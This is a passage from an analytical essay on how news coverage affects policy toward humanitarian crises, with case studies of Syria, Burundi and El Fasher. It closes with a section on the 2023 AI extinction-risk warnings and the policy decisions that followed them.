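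That report came out in mid-September, after the main decisions about a strike. The inspectors' samples reached the Netherlands only on 31 August, the day President Obama announced that he would ask Congress before striking. Governments had to judge the chemical attack from their own intelligence and the videos.

A year earlier Obama had called the use of chemical weapons a "red line", so he was already under pressure to respond to an attack like this one. Lyse Doucet (2018), the BBC's chief international correspondent, interviewed several of his senior advisers for *Syria & the CNN Effect*, and they told her that he initially supported air strikes. Philip Gordon, who handled the Middle East in the White House, thought that more than a thousand deaths were reason enough to act, but that pictures of choking children "created even more pressure". We can't tell from his account whether Obama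 would have been more willing to hold back without the pictures.

On 29 August the House of Commons voted against military action by 285 to 272. David Cameron, the British prime minister, is said to have told Obama that the reason was Iraq, where faulty intelligence had helped to justify the 2003 invasion. John Kerry, the Secretary of State, told Doucet that the vote had a "profound impact". Obama's legal adviser also reminded him that, as a candidate, he had said presidents should seek Congress's backing. Obama knew Congress was deeply sceptical, so turning to it made a strike much less likely.

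Voters were sceptical too. Most polls over the following month found clear majorities against missile strikes, and Gallup recorded some of the lowest support for any intervention it had asked about in 20 years. On 10 September Obama asked members of Congress and the public to watch the videos. He was using the pictures to persuade a public that had already seen many of them and still opposed a strike. This reversed the usual account of the CNN effect, in which television pictures rouse the public and a reluctant president gives way.

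The content of the coverage may partly explain this. Doucet cites a Pew Research Center survey which found that American cable channels gave the largest share of their Syria coverage to the debate over intervention. Al Jazeera America ran the most stories with a humanitarian focus, but even there they made up only 6 per cent. Under Robinson's model, such coverage should create little pressure. But the survey appeared in mid-September, after Obama had referred the question of a strike to Congress, which probably helped to make the debate the main story.

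Nobody was proposing a ground invasion, so the suggestion that coverage can prompt the use of air power doesn't fit this case. Obama and his military advisers doubted that air strikes would remain a small commitment. He kept asking "how does this end?", and some officials expected Russia and Iran to match anything the United States did.

On 14 September Russia and the United States agreed on a framework for removing Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria joined the treaty that bans them. The last of its declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes left the country the following June. The coverage may deserve some credit, because it added to the pressure behind the American threat, and Russia brokered the deal while that threat was pending. Kerry defended the agreement to Doucet, although it is now clear that Syria kept some of its stocks. SIPRI's *Chemical and biological security threats* lists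 chlorine attacks by the Syrian government in April 2014 and March 2015, and Obama did not respond to them with force.

Obama's advisers also blamed years of pressure from the press, Congress and allies for a covert programme to arm and train rebels, which reportedly cost a billion dollars a year. Obama doubted that it would work. One official said a rebel training scheme let the government "point to something". Officials had described similar gestures over Bosnia to Gowing, though those cost far less. But people who helped to run a failed programme have a motive to blame it on outside pressure. The idea of arming the rebels also had powerful supporters inside the government, as Hillary Clinton, Kerry's predecessor, and David Petraeus, the CIA director, had both argued for it.

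### The photograph of Alan Kurdi

On 2 September 2015 a photographer found the body of a small Syrian boy, Alan Kurdi, face down on a Turkish beach. More than 20 million people saw the picture on social media, and newspapers around the world put it on their front pages the next day. By then the war had killed about 250,000 people.

The effect on private giving is unusually easy to see, because the Swedish Red Cross had opened a fund for Syrian refugees on 4 August and had daily records from before the photograph. The fund received an average of 34,284 kronor a day in the week before the photograph appeared and 1,908,437 kronor a day in the week after, about 55 times as much. The daily average fell to 404,626 kronor in the second week and to 57,990 by the sixth, which was not significantly different from the level before the photograph. The number of refugees seeking asylum in Sweden stayed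 high throughout, so lower need does not explain the drop in donations.

Other refugee news that summer may have contributed to the rise. But on 27 August Austrian police had found 71 dead refugees in a lorry beside a motorway, and donations to the fund stayed low that week. This contrast suggests the photograph mattered more than the number of deaths in the news. It also fits experiments in which people respond more strongly to one identified victim than to several.

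Some of the generosity lasted. The number of people signing up for monthly donations rose from 106 in August to 1,061 in September, and hardly any had cancelled by January. These donors decided once, while they were moved by the picture, and their payments continued after the feeling faded.

The photograph's effect on asylum policy is harder to judge. Germany, the country most often associated with welcoming refugees that autumn, had stopped returning Syrians to the first European Union country they entered about a week before the photograph was taken. On the night of 4 September, Germany and Austria agreed to admit refugees who were walking from Hungary towards the Austrian border. The photograph may have made that decision more popular, but the governments also had to deal with thousands of people on a motorway. Germany brought back checks on its Austrian border nine days after the decision.

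Britain provides better evidence of an effect. On the day the photograph appeared, Cameron said that taking more and more refugees was not the answer. Five days later he promised to take 20,000 Syrians by 2020. Britain faced no sudden arrival of refugees comparable to Germany's, so the photograph and the criticism that followed it are the most likely explanation for why he changed position so quickly. The promise was also manageable, because officials would choose refugees from camps and communities near Syria and bring them over gradually. Britain still refused to join a scheme for sharing out refugees already in Europe.

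Britain kept working towards its pledge for years after public interest faded, and the programme reached its target in early 2021, a little late. Because it had a target, a budget and staff, it could continue without new photographs. Elsewhere, attitudes to refugees hardened within months. Sweden introduced border checks in November 2015 and then tightened its asylum rules. After Islamic State's attacks in Paris that month, politicians in Europe and the United States turned against refugees, partly on the basis of misinformation, according to *Moving media and conflict studies beyond the CNN effect* (Gilboa, Jumbert and colleagues, 2016). Between January and May 2016, 2,510 people died in boat disasters on the way to Europe.

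The photograph also did not change Western policy towards the fighting. In June 2016, 51 State Department officials signed a message urging Obama to use force to make Assad stop attacking civilians and negotiate, but he did not take their advice.

### Khan Shaykhun, April 2017

On 4 April 2017 a chemical attack killed nearly 100 people in and around Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town in northern Syria. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sent a fact-finding mission, which did not visit the site because of the danger. The OPCW (2017) reported that the use of sarin or a similar substance was "not questioned", even by the Syrian government. In October a joint OPCW-UN investigation said it was "confident" that Syria was responsible, as quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Syria chemical findings demand accountability* (2017).

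President Donald Trump had acted six months before that finding. Sixty-three hours after the attack, he ordered a strike with dozens of cruise missiles on a Syrian airfield. It was the first time the United States had deliberately attacked Assad's forces. A week earlier, members of his administration had said that removing Assad was not a priority.

Trump said that the attack on children had a "big impact" on him. He watched a lot of cable news and reportedly first saw the pictures on Fox News. The political scientist Daniel Drezner noted that most research had found little evidence for the CNN effect, but he guaranteed that it explained this decision. Matt Baum said in Harvard Kennedy School's *Turn around time* that a president who followed television so closely might be open to its influence, but that nobody knew whether coverage had caused the strike.

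The strike looks more like a weak effect than a strong one, because Trump acted without days of newspaper campaigning. It is one of the best candidates for a weak effect, since the decision was largely his and he described his reaction at the time.

But similar pictures had not persuaded Trump in 2013. As a private citizen, he had seen news of the Ghouta attack and repeatedly written "Do not attack Syria". By 2017 he was president and wanted to look different from Obama, whom he described to aides as weak. He was approaching his hundredth day in office with few successes. Some of his advisers thought Obama had damaged American credibility by not enforcing the red line, and the military offered Trump a strike big enough to send a signal but small enough to avoid a wider war. These circumstances made it attractive and easy for him to act on whatever desire to respond the pictures may have created.

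Doucet calls the strike a one-off. The administration went back to focusing on Islamic State, cancelled the covert programme to arm the rebels and did nothing about the barrel bombs that its press secretary had said it would not tolerate. Her essay appeared before April 2018, when the United States, Britain and France launched another limited strike after a chemical attack at Douma. Trump therefore seems to have adopted a narrow rule against chemical weapons, although he did not enforce it after every reported attack, and neither strike changed the course of the war.

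### What the two gas attacks have in common

The 2013 attack killed far more people than the 2017 attack but did not lead to a strike, so the death toll cannot explain the difference. Neither can the type of footage, since activists supplied much the same kind of pictures both times. The largest differences were the president and how he judged the risks. Obama was not convinced that a strike would end with a single act of punishment. Trump was willing to treat it as one, although the presence of Russian forces in Syria since 2015 had, if anything, made a strike more dangerous.

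The comparison also poses a problem for Bahador's theory that unexpected pictures help officials who already want to intervene. In Obama's government, Hillary Clinton and Kerry both argued for targeted military action at different times, and many of the most senior officials agreed. The pictures strengthened their case, but these officials could not overrule a president who distrusted decisions "based on emotion". Perhaps the theory works best when the president is undecided, as Bill Clinton was over Bosnia in 1995 and Trump probably was in 2017.

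### What social media changed

Ben Rhodes, Obama's deputy national security adviser, recalled that the footage of children in Ghouta was on the president's mind. Doucet says that it reached Obama through social media, not television. Rob Malley, Obama's Middle East coordinator, said that the moment between an event and knowing about it, when officials could think, "simply doesn't exist anymore". James Baker had complained about the same accelerant effect in the 1990s, but now the film was unverified.

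Activists could now publish images of a massacre on social media without a foreign correspondent, but they still depended heavily on news editors to bring them to the people who made decisions. Anne Patterson, a senior State Department official, said that people in Washington began the day at five in the morning by reading the mainstream media. Gilboa and his co-authors cite evidence that a surge on social media often follows traditional coverage rather than prompting it.

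Officials also had to convince people that the images were real. Western governments paid for media operations that promoted moderate rebels, and Russian state media promoted Assad. In 2016 a picture of Omran Daqneesh, a dust-covered five-year-old in an ambulance in Aleppo, spread around the world. Kerry took a copy into talks with the Russian foreign minister, but Russian, Syrian and Chinese state media dismissed the picture as propaganda, and critics pointed out that the photographer had posed with fighters who had beheaded a child. Rhodes said that officials would "end up in a debate over the facts" while they were trying to decide what to do.

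Most of the footage had no such impact, because there was so much of it. ECFR's *The 'CNN Effect' Dies in Syria* quotes the view that the amount of information and doubts about whether it is real contribute to hopelessness. The Columbia Journalism Review quotes Josie Ensor, a correspondent for the *Telegraph*, on how hard it was to accept that her work had had "so little impact".

American officials named one battle in which cameras at the front did make a difference. In 2014 Kurdish fighters were fighting Islamic State for Kobani, a Syrian town on the Turkish border, and television crews could film the battle from Turkey using the old method of a fixed camera and a daily report. Gordon said that the United States acted there partly because the town "raised more questions than anonymous villages no one was watching". But the American government also wanted to fight Islamic State, was looking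 for local allies against it, and already valued Kurdish fighters in Iraq.

### Moving beyond the CNN effect

In their 2016 article, Gilboa, Jumbert, Jason Miklian and Robinson argue that research should move beyond the CNN effect. Researchers had mostly studied how American news affected American policy. They propose following a story through six levels of media, from a local radio station to Facebook and Twitter, and in both directions. For example, a rebel group may publish a video to win foreign support, and foreign coverage may then reach people in the war zone and change how they see the group. Emigrants may also send money because of news from home that no Western network carries.

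This describes Syria better than a model with one government and one national press. It also explains why more media need not mean more pressure, since campaigners have more ways to publish but each reaches a smaller part of a divided audience. However, the article is mainly a plan for research and does not test its claims. Tracing how a video travelled from Ghouta to Washington would not show whether Obama would have decided differently without it.

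Bahador disputes the view, once held by many scholars, that the attacks of 11 September 2001 ended the CNN effect by giving American foreign policy a clear enemy again, as the Cold War had. He reasoned that if this were right, the press should have paid less attention to wars outside the "war on terror". He compared coverage in 1995–2001 with coverage in 2002–2008 and found that stories about the two such wars that continued throughout, in Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo, rose by 35 per cent, from 6,135 to 8,278.

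That is weaker support than it looks, since total coverage of the eight conflicts in his sample nearly doubled, largely because of the Iraq war, and the two countries' share fell from 5.4 to 3.8 per cent. His figures do show that the press did not simply follow the official list of enemies, since Somalia's share also fell after the country became part of the war on terror.

Robinson was more pessimistic in his overview for E-International Relations, written during the Ghouta crisis. He thought the media were much less likely to influence high-level decisions than in the 1990s, because governments had become better at managing public perceptions and the war on terror had shaped how journalists saw the world. His main example was the campaign that persuaded many Americans and Britons that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

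Obama and Cameron wanted to strike Syria in 2013 and had pictures of a real chemical attack. Many voters and legislators still would not support a strike, partly because of what their governments had told them about Iraq ten years before.

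## Warnings before the killing: why coverage seldom helps prevention

Governments saw the pictures of the gas attacks in Syria and of Alan Kurdi only after the victims had died. The same is true of nearly all the coverage researchers have used to test the CNN effect. Acting on a warning means acting earlier, when action is often cheaper and could save more people, but there is much less to show on television.

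### Why a forecast is poor news

Researchers publish forecasts of mass killing. Håvard Hegre, a peace researcher, describes two forecasting systems in an essay for *Taking Stock of Early Warning for Atrocity Prevention* by Zapata, Abdulshafi and colleagues (2022). The Early Warning Project, launched by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum with Dartmouth College, estimates the risk that a new mass killing (more than 1,000 deaths within a year) will begin in a country in the next two years. ViEWS forecasts whether violence will kill at least 25 people in a given country in a given month. Hegre wants future systems to give probabilities for a range of death tolls, such as a 5 per cent chance of more than 1,000 deaths and a 50 per cent chance of more than 500.

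An official planning next year's budget could use those figures. A news editor would find them much harder to use, because nothing has happened yet, there is nobody to film, and nothing requires the story to run on a particular day, or at all. A good forecast will also usually look like a false alarm. If forecasters correctly give twenty countries a 5 per cent risk each, about nineteen of them will have no massacre.

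In *Media Coverage* (1997), a study for the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict, Nik Gowing argues that coverage usually comes too late for prevention because the mere possibility of fighting does not attract cameras. People planning a war also hide their preparations. Diplomats and aid agencies rarely learn of secret arms deliveries in time, and journalists are even less likely to.

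Concerns about money make editors even less likely to cover a conflict before the killing starts. Gowing had heard senior editors say that if they didn't cover a conflict, nobody would know the difference. Emma Bonino, then the European Union's commissioner for humanitarian affairs, said that for a crisis to reach prime time, "Deaths are essential, preferably hundreds of them."

Reporters may also misunderstand how mass killing begins. Allan Thompson, who edited the collection on the media and Rwanda, told two later researchers that journalists treat atrocities "like typhoons and hurricanes rather than being like climate change", according to King's College London's *Media's potential to curb mass atrocity 'often unrealised'* (2025). Reporters who think of a massacre as a sudden disaster rather than a process will wait for it to happen. They could report earlier, when militias are being armed,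 but that story is harder to get and more likely to turn out wrong.

### Thirteen emergencies

Most emergencies get little coverage even after people have started dying. Livingston compared need with coverage from January 1995 to mid-May 1996 and found a gap well beyond Bosnia and Tajikistan. The table shows seven of his thirteen emergencies. Its last column gives the smallest and largest shares of an outlet's mentions that went to each country.

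| Country | Share of people at risk | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 14% | 1.2% to 4.8% |
| Sudan | 14% | 0.6% to 3.5% |
| Somalia | 14% | 5.1% to 6.6% |
| Bosnia | 13% | 43.7% to 66.7% |
| Ethiopia | 11% | 0% to 0.3% |
| Iraq | 5% | 10.2% to 14.6% |
| Haiti | 3% | 6.7% to 11.3% |

Afghanistan and Sudan each had slightly more people at risk than Bosnia, but together they received about a ninth as many mentions. Ethiopia had at least three million people at risk, but in more than sixteen months CNN mentioned it three times and ABC never did.

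Iraq and Haiti support Livingston's view that coverage follows American forces and official action. Both had few people at risk compared with other countries on the list, but the United States had sent troops to Haiti in 1994 and was still patrolling Iraqi airspace. But the count includes any mention of a country, so a story about Iraqi weapons counts as much as one about Iraqi hunger. If anything, the figures overstate how much attention news organisations paid to suffering in the countries they covered most.

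Livingston counted emergencies already under way, so his figures don't measure how the press covers a danger before it becomes an emergency. But an editor who has no room for three million Ethiopians in need is unlikely to run a story about people who may be in need next year.

Virgil Hawkins argues in *Media and Conflict* (2000) that saturation coverage of one conflict comes at the expense of others, much as the Olympics pushed natural disasters off American television. Even video does not always overcome this. In March 2011, soldiers in Côte d'Ivoire shot at unarmed women, killing seven people and injuring more than 100, and somebody posted a video on YouTube. In *Why do some conflicts get more media coverage than others* (The Indypendent, 2013), Hawkins called the clip a "perfect storm" for attracting attention but said it received very little. The world was watching Libya at the time,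 and Egypt had just had its revolution.

A neglected war can become news for reasons that have little to do with how many people are dying. The war in Darfur, in western Sudan, began in 2003, but American media did not give it sustained coverage until 2004. Hawkins, in *Why Darfur (and Why Not the D. R. Congo)?*, gives three reasons for the coverage: American political interest, a simple account of the conflict as genocide, and the tenth anniversary of the genocide in Rwanda. Editors can plan a story around the date of an anniversary, but a forecast gives them no such date.

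The war in the Democratic Republic of Congo was far deadlier but had none of these advantages. An estimated 1,000 people were dying there every day, mostly from hunger and disease. Crisis Group, which researches conflicts, got so many questions from journalists about why the media weren't covering Congo that one of its staff called the "coverage of noncoverage" absurd.

Media coverage of conflict is still uneven. Reuters Institute's *Why some wars don't make headlines* cites research by Chloe Yarnell, who found a median of more than 1,600 articles per civilian death from conflict in high-income countries, compared with 17 in low-income ones. Rich countries have few such deaths, which raises their figure, but that is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

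### Money that follows the cameras

The media's choice of which conflicts to cover may affect policy even if coverage rarely forces a government to intervene. Jakobsen (2000), in *Focus on the CNN Effect Misses the Point*, argues that researchers have studied the wrong effect. He says the media ignore most conflicts most of the time, cover a few while the fighting lasts, and give negligible coverage to what comes before and after. Because funding follows coverage, donors in the 1990s moved money from preventing wars and rebuilding countries to short-term emergency relief, which he considers less cost-effective. Jakobsen thinks this indirect effect is far greater than any direct effect on decisions to send or withdraw troops.

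If he is right, the CNN effect could do harm even when it brings food to hungry people, because the money might have done more good if spent earlier somewhere else. Few people would notice, because the media rarely cover mediation programmes or their cancellation.

The first part of his argument is stronger than the second. Livingston's count, Gowing's study and the history of Burundi all support the claim that coverage is selective and late. *Peace process or just peace deal* makes a similar criticism of the reporting of peace negotiations, though it relies partly on Jakobsen for the general pattern.

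It is much harder to show that coverage moved the money. There were many visible emergencies in the 1990s, and donors might have spent more on relief even without television coverage. The aid officials whom Scott, Bunce and Wright interviewed said that news influenced their emergency reserves but not their annual humanitarian allocations. Van Belle found that coverage had stopped being a significant influence on American disaster aid by about 1990, just when Jakobsen thinks coverage was drawing money to relief. Coverage could still have shifted the money gradually, because ministers set the size of the relief budget and they watch the news too. But Jakobsen compares the two effects by judgement, without measuring them.

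### Burundi, 1993–1996

Burundi, Rwanda's southern neighbour, also has a Hutu majority and a Tutsi minority. In October 1993 Tutsi soldiers murdered its first elected Hutu president, and mass killing followed. About 50,000 people died that year. According to Livingston, the American broadcast networks ignored the story.

George Alagiah of the BBC reported on the killing in October, but hardly anyone followed up his reports, and governments did not respond. One aid organisation, whose work included warning of such crises, told Gowing that this was the only one that had caught it by surprise. Gowing suggests that Alagiah's reports came too late to help diplomats prevent the violence and too early for the death toll to shock the public. In hindsight, they were also a warning about the region, because the genocide in Rwanda began less than six months later.

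The killing in Burundi continued with almost no coverage, at about 100 deaths a day by one estimate. Then, in July 1996, attackers massacred at least 304 people at Bugendana. Mourners stoned the president at the funeral, and he took refuge at the American embassy. The army seized power, and reporters arrived with satellite dishes.

The UN tried to use media coverage of Burundi to prevent another genocide. Sylvana Foa, the secretary-general's spokeswoman, went on television to beg governments to act before viewers saw babies hacked to death. She and Kofi Annan, then head of UN peacekeeping, hoped to shame the United States and other powers into providing the political and logistical support they had refused for Rwanda. A State Department spokesman replied that the United States could not lead everywhere. Within days, a bombing at the Atlanta Olympics pushed Burundi out of the news, although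 the killing there continued.

Two months before the coup, while the press was almost silent, the Clinton administration proposed a UN force to stop Burundi from becoming another Rwanda. Madeleine Albright called the country "a car driving in slow motion over a cliff" and criticised France for blocking the plan. The most serious American attempt at prevention therefore came before the coverage, and the coverage did not lead to its revival.

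The proposal still committed the Americans to little. When the UN later asked for help with transport and supplies, they refused, and Gowing reports that unannounced American support for Tutsi interests in the region ruled out an intervention with American backing. Officials probably acted in the spring because they remembered Rwanda. If criticism in the press had helped to make that memory painful, coverage of Rwanda may have done more than coverage of Burundi to make them act.

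Gowing also considers whether publicity can make prevention harder. Negotiators on camera often perform for their supporters and then struggle to compromise. The UN envoy in Burundi, Ahmedou Ould-Abdallah, worked quietly for years and had some success, partly because there were no cameras to inflame the factions. But he asked to leave because governments gave him so little political support and so few resources. Press attention might have helped him get more of both.

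### What makes an official believe a warning

Gowing attributes the failure to act mainly to national interest. Officials may be horrified by what they see, but they do not think stopping it is worth what it would take. In December 1994, heads of state and government were discussing conflict prevention at a European security summit in Budapest when television began to show Russian aircraft bombing the airport at Grozny, in Chechnya. Delegations could see the pictures in their rooms at the conference centre. Some delegates muttered their concern, but no state was willing to confront Russia over what it called an internal matter.

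Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto think explanations of this kind are too quick to "blame decision-makers' lack of receptivity and political will", as Meyer put it in King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019). They wanted to know which warnings officials had received and whether they were convincing. Their book, *Warning about War* (2019), compares warnings given to the American, British and German governments and to three international organisations, and looks closely at Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014.

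The book's last chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* by Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), argues that earlier researchers counted too many documents as warnings. In most reports, analysts and diplomats did not say plainly that they were warning of anything, but hedged the warning or buried it in routine reporting. A historian who knows what happened next will notice the one alarming paragraph, but the official who received it may have had dozens of similar reports to read that week.

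The chapter identifies six factors that matter most:

- how difficult the danger is to diagnose
- how much the government has at stake politically in the country
- the ability and credibility of the people warning from inside the government
- whether a few credible outsiders take up the warning
- how many other problems are competing for attention
- whether existing policy has already biased officials for or against the message

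News coverage can affect some of these factors, mainly by making outsiders heard and by moving a country up the agenda. It can do little to change a government's stake in the country.

De Franco, in her essay for Zapata and colleagues, describes warning as persuasion that depends heavily on trust. An official is more likely to listen to a colleague or correspondent with a good record than to a stranger with better evidence. The most effective warners are often senior officials who know whom to contact, when and how. At the start of a crisis, though, journalists and aid workers may have more reason than an analyst to raise the alarm and less fear of damaging their careers if they are wrong. Later, officials whose private warnings have failed may leak them to the press. Andrew Natsios did something similar over Somalia. De Franco also notes that a warning can come too early to be useful to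 someone already busy with current crises.

Warners also have to decide what to ask for. In *How to warn*, Meyer and Otto (2016) advise organisations to fit a warning's content and timing to the person receiving it. They say organisations that can't offer credible advice on what to do should concentrate on good reporting, because weak proposals may damage their credibility. Roméo Dallaire's request for about 5,000 troops in Rwanda shows the limits of this advice. The request was specific and came from the commander on the spot, but within two weeks the Security Council voted to cut his force.

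This research suggests that counting articles may miss the most important coverage. A single report by a correspondent whom the right official trusts could matter more than a week on the front pages. Robinson would call this a weak effect. The research also usefully corrects the idea that officials always knew and never cared. But officials who find a warning unconvincing may have hoped to find it so, and Gowing says that governments increasingly use doubts about press reports as an excuse to do nothing. All four of the book's main cases ended in violence, so they can show why some warnings were more persuasive than others, but not what it takes for a warning to prevent a war.

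### El Fasher, 2024–2025

The siege of El Fasher, in Darfur, suggests that better warnings alone would not be enough to prevent mass killing. War broke out in April 2023 between Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that grew out of the militias of the earlier Darfur war. Later that year the RSF and its allies killed thousands of people in El Geneina, another city in Darfur, many of them from the Masalit ethnic group. By the spring of 2024 El Fasher was the army's last major stronghold in Darfur, and the RSF was closing in on it.

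The warnings were early, public and specific. On 19 April 2024 a senior UN aid official told the Security Council that 800,000 people in El Fasher were in extreme and immediate danger. Ten days later Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador to the UN, said the city was on the brink of a large-scale massacre. On 13 June the Council passed Resolution 2736, which demanded that the RSF end the siege. In August, food-security experts confirmed famine in Zamzam, a huge camp for displaced people just outside the city.

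The RSF ignored the resolution, and the Council did not enforce it. In April 2025 the RSF overran Zamzam, killed hundreds of people and drove out about 400,000.

Few reporters could reach El Fasher, but Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab monitored the city using satellite images and published a long series of reports. In late August 2025 it reported that the RSF had built more than 31 kilometres of earth walls around the city, which would make it very hard for civilians to escape. The images were about as clear a visual warning as anyone could get before the massacre, but they showed only lines in the sand, with no victims for viewers to identify with.

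El Fasher fell on 26 October 2025. The UN estimated that about 260,000 civilians were still there. Fighters filmed themselves shooting unarmed people and posted the videos online. The Yale lab released images showing objects the size of human bodies and reddish patches on the ground. The World Health Organization said that more than 460 people had reportedly died in an attack on the Saudi Maternity Hospital.

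News organisations reported on the siege throughout, but mostly in scattered stories that competed with coverage of Gaza and Ukraine. After the city fell, it was a leading story around the world for days. This timing closely matches Jakobsen's description, though measuring the difference in coverage would require an article count like Livingston's.

Governments then did more, though none sent troops. The Security Council condemned the attack on 30 October, and the UN Human Rights Council ordered an investigation in November. By mid-December, the European Union and Britain had imposed sanctions on the RSF's deputy leader. On 19 November, President Trump said that he would work on ending the war and that the Saudi crown prince had asked him to. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had called for a three-month truce in September, before the city fell. On 6 November,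 the RSF said it accepted a truce, but the fighting continued.

The coverage probably hastened the sanctions and the investigation, which required little of governments and came too late for the people who had died. It is less likely to explain the diplomacy, which had begun earlier and continued partly at an ally's request.

The warnings met several of the conditions that Meyer and his co-authors consider important. They were plain, came from credible people inside and outside governments, and reached the Security Council. But the requests were difficult to meet because putting real pressure on the RSF meant confronting the United Arab Emirates, a wealthy partner of both the United States and Britain. UN experts had found credible evidence that the Emirates was arming the RSF, though the Emirates denied it. National interest seems to explain the inaction better than any defect in the warnings.

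Uncertain timing may have contributed. The massacre that Thomas-Greenfield feared in April 2024 came eighteen months later. Each month the city held out, busy officials had another reason to think they could wait longer, although people inside were starving.

### Journalists who were early enough

Some reporters have raised an alarm and got a response. Gowing names two cases in which he thinks television had a direct effect, the Kurdish refugees in 1991 and the Muslims trapped in Srebrenica in 1993. He says the operation in northern Iraq arguably prevented renewed slaughter. He probably gives television too much credit for the American decision to intervene there, and Turkey too little. The safe area at Srebrenica lasted only two years. But in both places the response came while most of the people at risk were still alive.

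In both cases, journalists were reporting a crisis that had already begun. The Kurds had fled, and the Serbs had surrounded Srebrenica. The reports on the Bosnian prison camps in 1992 also came after the killing had begun, but they probably saved lives. Journalists seem most able to help at this stage, when there is something to film but worse is still to come. Gowing found it hard to identify any case in which coverage before a conflict had led governments to prevent it.

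The absence of known cases in which coverage led to prevention is weaker evidence than it looks, because successful prevention leaves little to find. If a foreign minister reads a correspondent's report and quietly sends a mediator, and no massacre follows, researchers are unlikely to study the case. *Media and Mass Atrocity Prevention* (2025) also notes that most studies have concentrated on humanitarian aid and support for intervention, and have paid less attention to prevention.

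Meyer and De Franco recommend long-term investment in independent local journalism and training for reporters in what drives mass violence. They also point to partnerships in which local reporters supply stories that international outlets can publish beyond the reach of censors. Researchers at Binghamton University examined hashtag campaigns on Syria and Canada and concluded that social media can help people spot early signs of violence. All this could reveal dangers sooner. It would have helped most in Burundi in 1993, where the violence surprised even aid workers, and much less in El Fasher, where governments had been publicly discussing the danger for a year and a half.

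## AI warnings in 2023: open letters, headlines and the decisions that followed

Forecasts of mass killing rarely become news before anyone has died. But in the spring of 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives made front pages around the world by warning that the technology they were building might one day cause human extinction, though it had no victims yet. Journalists could tie the story to a product that readers could try for themselves, the chatbot ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI had released on 30 November 2022. They could also report that some of the people giving the warning were selling the product.

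There were three main warnings in 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed it (Goudarzi, 2023). On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that day that more than 350 people working in AI had signed the statement, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and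 Anthropic.

### How much coverage there was

Press coverage of AI had jumped well before the first open letter. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles from 18 heavily visited English-language news sites and compared the six months before ChatGPT's launch with the six months after. The average rose from 132 articles a month to 842, and warning language became three times as common in sentences about AI. In 400 sentences about danger that the researchers coded by hand, the share that presented AI as the source rose from about a third to about two thirds. Much of that increase concerned fraud and other specific abuses, but vague or very broad threats also roughly doubled.

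Their second period ended on 31 May, a day after the extinction statement, so the figures cover the build-up to the statement but almost none of the reaction. JRC (2025), a report from the European Commission's research service, covers a longer period. It counts 293,729 mainstream articles on generative AI between January 2022 and July 2025, with peaks in January 2023, May 2023 and early 2024. The warnings may explain the May peak, but new products and draft laws were also in the news that month. Hinton's departure seems to have caught readers' interest. Corzo (2023), in *The narratives shaping Artificial Intelligence discourse in 2023*, found that it caused the biggest spike in online engagement of the year to that point, though her employer, NewsWhip, sells this kind of data.

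Extinction was a small part of the coverage. On 8 June, Nerlich (2023) searched British newspapers for AI together with the phrase "existential risk" and found only about 200 articles going back to 2007, as reported in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that existential risks appeared in 6.7 per cent of the North American coverage of AI's harms in its sample and 9 per cent of the European coverage. In Sweden, *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that articles on short-term risks increased far more than articles on long-term ones. On the day of the extinction statement, CNN (2023) complained that newsrooms were treating it as just another headline and that some had left it off their homepages.

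Coverage of AI was extensive but hardly met the other conditions in Robinson's model, because the pause letter was addressed mainly to companies and nobody had yet been hurt in the way the signatories feared. A strong effect was therefore unlikely. The warnings were more likely to move AI up ministers' agendas or speed up work that officials had already begun.

| Decision | Under way before the pause letter | What it asked of developers | What happened later |
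|---|---|---|---|
| American companies' commitments, 21 July 2023 | Voluntary federal guidance on AI risks | Test models before release, protect them from theft, label AI-generated content; no penalties | Eight more companies joined in September 2023 |
| American executive order, 30 October 2023 | The same guidance | Report very large training runs and the results of safety tests | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |
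| Bletchley Park summit, 1–2 November 2023 | No announced plan | Let governments test new models, voluntarily | Further summits, with less emphasis on safety |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, agreed 8 December 2023 | A draft law from 2021, extended to such models in 2022 | Document models; for the most powerful, assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents | Applied from August 2025 |

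### Washington

The Biden administration had an AI policy before the open letters of 2023. In October 2022 the White House published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which was mostly about discrimination, privacy and unsafe automated decisions. In the same month, before ChatGPT was released, the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The restrictions cost American companies far more than the commitments of 2023 did. The government imposed them because of military competition and did not need press coverage to prompt it.

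On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House. The extinction statement came out almost four weeks later, so it can't have started the talks that led to the July commitments. The pause letter came early enough to have done so, but OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days before the letter, and officials could see for themselves what it did. The effect of the warnings is hard to separate from the effect of the technology itself, just as the effect of pictures of a massacre is hard to separate from the effect of the massacre.

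Comments by Bruce Reed, President Biden's deputy chief of staff, suggest that Biden responded to demonstrations of AI at least as much as to scientists' letters. Reed told the Associated Press that Biden had been "as impressed and alarmed as anyone", and gave the examples of fake images of Biden and his dog, bad computer-written poetry and cloned voices. He added that Biden had found more to worry about when he watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is a rogue AI. Reed may have picked examples that voters would enjoy.

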